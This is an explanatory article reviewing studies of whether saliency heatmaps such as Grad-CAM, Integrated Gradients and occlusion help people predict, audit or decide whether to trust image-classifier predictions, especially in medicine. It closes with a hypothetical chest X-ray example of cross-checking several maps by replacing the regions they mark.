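People use attribution maps for at least three purposes, and a map can serve one but fail at another. A developer may want to learn how a model behaves well enough to predict its output on new images. An auditor may need maps that reveal faults, such as reliance on the background, without too many false alarms. A doctor may use a map to decide whether to accept a prediction, and it helps only if the doctor then accepts more correct predictions or rejects more wrong ones. Many studies instead ask people whether they like, understand or trust a map, which doesn't measure how well it serves any of these purposes.

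### Predicting what a model will do

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested the first use with 1,150 people recruited online. Participants studied five images along with a network's predictions, then guessed its output for seven new images, and repeated this twice. Some participants also saw heatmaps while studying. Nobody saw a heatmap while guessing, so the maps couldn't help by giving away the answer.

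In the first of three tasks, a biased network told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. The second used leaves from two plant families, and the third used photographs of kit foxes and red foxes. In both animal tasks, the network was wrong on half of the images, so being able to tell the animals apart was little help in predicting its answers.

The table shows participants' accuracy divided by the accuracy of people who saw no heatmaps. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement. The control in the last row is a saliency map in the older sense from vision science, which doesn't use the network.

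| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients (IG) | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency map (gradient) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM raised participants' average accuracy on the huskies and wolves from about 62 to 82 percent, but no method helped with the foxes. The type of heatmap accounted for about 9 percent of the variation in scores on the huskies and wolves and 4 percent on the leaves.

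Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the network's output, but not which features of those parts mattered. If a map highlights a fox's ears, people still don't know whether the network responded to the ears' length, shape or colour. The maps were also less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, which is consistent with this explanation.

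Faithfulness, as measured by a deletion test, did not predict which maps would help people. On the husky and leaf tasks, some of the methods with the best deletion scores helped least. The comparison covers only six methods and three tasks, but it is a reason not to choose a method for human readers by its deletion score alone.

SHAP can also leave people unsure about new cases. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), 36 of 46 participants who had seen SHAP or LIME explanations said they didn't have enough information to apply them to a new example.

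### Finding a model's faults

The husky result also shows that heatmaps can help people find a fault. But people can easily see that snow is a bad reason to call an animal a wolf, and snow covers an area large enough for even a coarse map to mark. The earlier experiments with blurred backgrounds and other hidden faults were much less encouraging.

In medicine, people often check a network by comparing its heatmap with the region an expert marks. Elangovan and Ting cite a benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven attribution methods did worse than radiologists. The methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM (a variant that uses no gradients), IG, DeepLIFT, LRP and Occlusion. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on the test images, and three others marked the same images independently to provide a human baseline.

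The benchmark measured intersection over union (IoU), which is how closely the marked area matches the first two radiologists' outline, and hit rate, which is how often the heatmap's highest-scoring pixel, or the single point chosen by a radiologist, falls inside that outline. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its average IoU was 24 percent lower than the human benchmark and its hit rate 29 percent lower. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76 and 66 percent. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the human benchmark for two findings, collapsed lung tissue and consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), but its hit rate was never significantly higher.

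Grad-CAM did worse on small, elongated or irregularly shaped findings. It also tended to merge separate findings into one large area. The researchers suspect the coarse grid is partly responsible. If 14 by 14 cells cover an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is more than 140 pixels across, which is too coarse to outline a thin tube. The maps matched the experts better when the network was more confident, although the rank correlation was only 0.285.

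These results don't show whether the maps or the networks were at fault. The network was very good at detecting medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the device only 35.5 percent of the time. The network may have relied on something else that often appears in X-rays of patients with such devices, in which case Grad-CAM marked it correctly. Or the network may have used the device and Grad-CAM missed it. The overlap would be low in both cases, so someone who always attributes low overlap to the network could reject a good network.

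*Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence* reports that radiographers disagreed with an AI system's heatmaps 45.8 percent of the time, but their disagreement doesn't show whether the system had used the wrong evidence.

A good match isn't conclusive either. An enlarged heart is in roughly the same place on every frontal X-ray, so a map that always marked that place would score well without reflecting the network. The human markings may also be wrong. In *On the Explainability of Vision-Language Models in Art History* (2026), participants ranked heatmaps by how well they matched regions people had marked in paintings. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and LayerCAM ranked near the bottom. But for a Botticelli painting, participants often marked other figures as the Virgin Mary, so a map that correctly excluded those figures would have matched their markings less well.

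### Deciding whether to accept a prediction

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) studied this use with 950 participants, 50 for each combination of method and task. They tested Grad-CAM and three networks designed to explain themselves, using bird photographs and ImageNet. They hid the class names so that participants had to rely on the explanations.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. When shown Grad-CAM heatmaps for the bird photographs, they accepted 72.4 percent of the correct predictions and 67.2 percent of the incorrect ones. On ImageNet, they accepted 70.8 and 55.2 percent. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance to confirmation bias. However, no group judged predictions without an explanation, so participants may have tended to accept predictions even without the heatmaps.

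In another task, participants saw four heatmaps of the same photograph, each for a different class. They picked which class they thought was correct and which they thought the network had predicted. Random guesses would be right 25 percent of the time.

| Grad-CAM | Birds, network right | Birds, network wrong | ImageNet, network right | ImageNet, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% | 51.2% | 30.0% |
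| Found the network's prediction | 69.2% | 53.6% | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, participants identified the class it had predicted about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they identified the correct class hardly more often than chance. The heatmaps therefore gave participants information about the network's choice but didn't show them that it was wrong. Even a perfectly faithful map could have this effect, because it shows which evidence the network used, not whether the network interpreted that evidence correctly.

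Studies often compare doctors who have both an AI prediction and a heatmap with doctors who have neither. To isolate the effect of the heatmap, researchers also have to test the prediction alone. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that did this with 35 neurosurgeons and 25 brain scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5 percent without AI, 87.7 percent with the AI's predictions, and 88.5 percent with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps. The last increase was not statistically significant.

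Ud Din and colleagues still list the rise from 82.5 to 88.5 percent among the positive effects of explanations. Their overall count, in which 23 of 34 studies found explanations improved medical decisions, may therefore include improvements that came from the predictions instead. Most of the 51 studies in their review were also small, with a median of 10 clinicians.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that explanations of various kinds improved performance in 5 of 13 studies, had no effect in 6 and made it worse in 2.

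Some favourable results may have another explanation. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with Grad-CAM, and they read the scans about 25 percent faster. But they read each scan without the heatmap first, so both improvements could come partly from seeing the scan a second time.

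Ud Din and colleagues report that 45 physicians in a working emergency department received a model's predictions with Grad-CAM maps but did not change their diagnoses, even though the model was highly accurate.

Heatmaps may be least helpful when the AI is wrong. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and Shepard (2023) randomly assigned clinicians in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The study included 457 clinicians, according to OR Manager's *AI model explanations fail to combat bias* (2023). Compared with no AI, an ordinary model with image-based explanations raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and the study concludes that explanations did not prevent the harm. The explanations explicitly marked irrelevant evidence, such as low bone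 density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), seeing an AI's prediction improved participants' accuracy but hardly changed their confidence. Adding an explanation raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not improve accuracy further.

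### Does seeing several maps help?

If one heatmap can make people too confident, adding a second that agrees with it might make them more so, while a conflicting one might make them more careful. None of the studies above tested either possibility. Krishna and colleagues showed people pairs of conflicting explanations but told them to assume the prediction was correct. The experiment could therefore measure which explanation people preferred, but not whether the conflict helped them notice a mistake.

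In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students compared three saliency maps of the same image side by side and chose the one they found easiest to understand. The maps came from one method applied to three differently trained models, so this study also doesn't show how agreement between methods affects confidence.

The closest evidence comes from written explanations. In *Dissenting Explanations* (2023), people using a model to help spot deceptive reviews relied less on its mistakes when they also saw an explanation that argued against its prediction. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found that people were less likely to agree with a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. But a few participants in *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) felt stuck when an explanation based on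 a claim's wording conflicted with one based on its social context.

Conflicting heatmaps may not help in the same way. A written objection gives a reason to doubt the prediction, but two heatmaps can differ just because one measures sensitivity and the other measures contribution.

### What to do with several maps

Someone who has several maps of the same prediction can learn more by testing them than by looking for the most convincing one. The following steps combine the evidence from this and earlier sections:

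1. Write down what each map explains. This includes the class, whether the method used its score or probability, the layer, the baseline or replacement values, and whether the software removed signs, clipped large values or rescaled the colours. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such assumptions.
2. Choose methods that differ in kind. Grad-CAM, IG with its attributions summed over regions, and occlusion make a more informative set than methods whose formulas are equivalent for the network. Keep every map, including those that disagree. Elangovan and Ting warn that developers could otherwise report only the method that makes their network look stable.
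3. Run a randomization test on the network's weights, as described earlier, and discount any map that hardly changes.
4. Replace the marked regions and run the network again. Do the same with an unmarked region of similar size, and use more than one kind of replacement.

Colin and colleagues note that a removal test favours methods that use the same replacement internally, so the choice of replacement matters in the last step.

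Suppose a network gives an X-ray a 90 percent probability of pneumonia. Grad-CAM and occlusion mark a patch of lung, while IG marks a metal letter that the hospital placed in the corner. The table shows hypothetical results for three replacements.

| Region replaced | Blurred copy | Same area of another X-ray | Plain grey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung patch | 86% | 88% | 52% |
| Metal letter | 41% | 38% | 45% |
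| Unmarked patch | 89% | 90% | 84% |

Replacing the letter lowers the probability every time, so the network almost certainly relies on it. Two of the three maps missed the letter, so a majority vote among them would have picked the wrong region. The lung patch has a large effect only when it is turned grey, possibly because a grey area in the lung is unnatural.

If replacing either region alone had made no difference, the next test would be to replace both at once, because either might be enough to support the prediction. An auditor should also repeat the test on other X-rays, with and without the letter, to find out whether the fault is general. The result already gives the doctor good reason not to rely on this prediction. If the lung patch had mattered instead, the doctor would still need to examine it, because the network could have used the right region and still interpreted it incorrectly.
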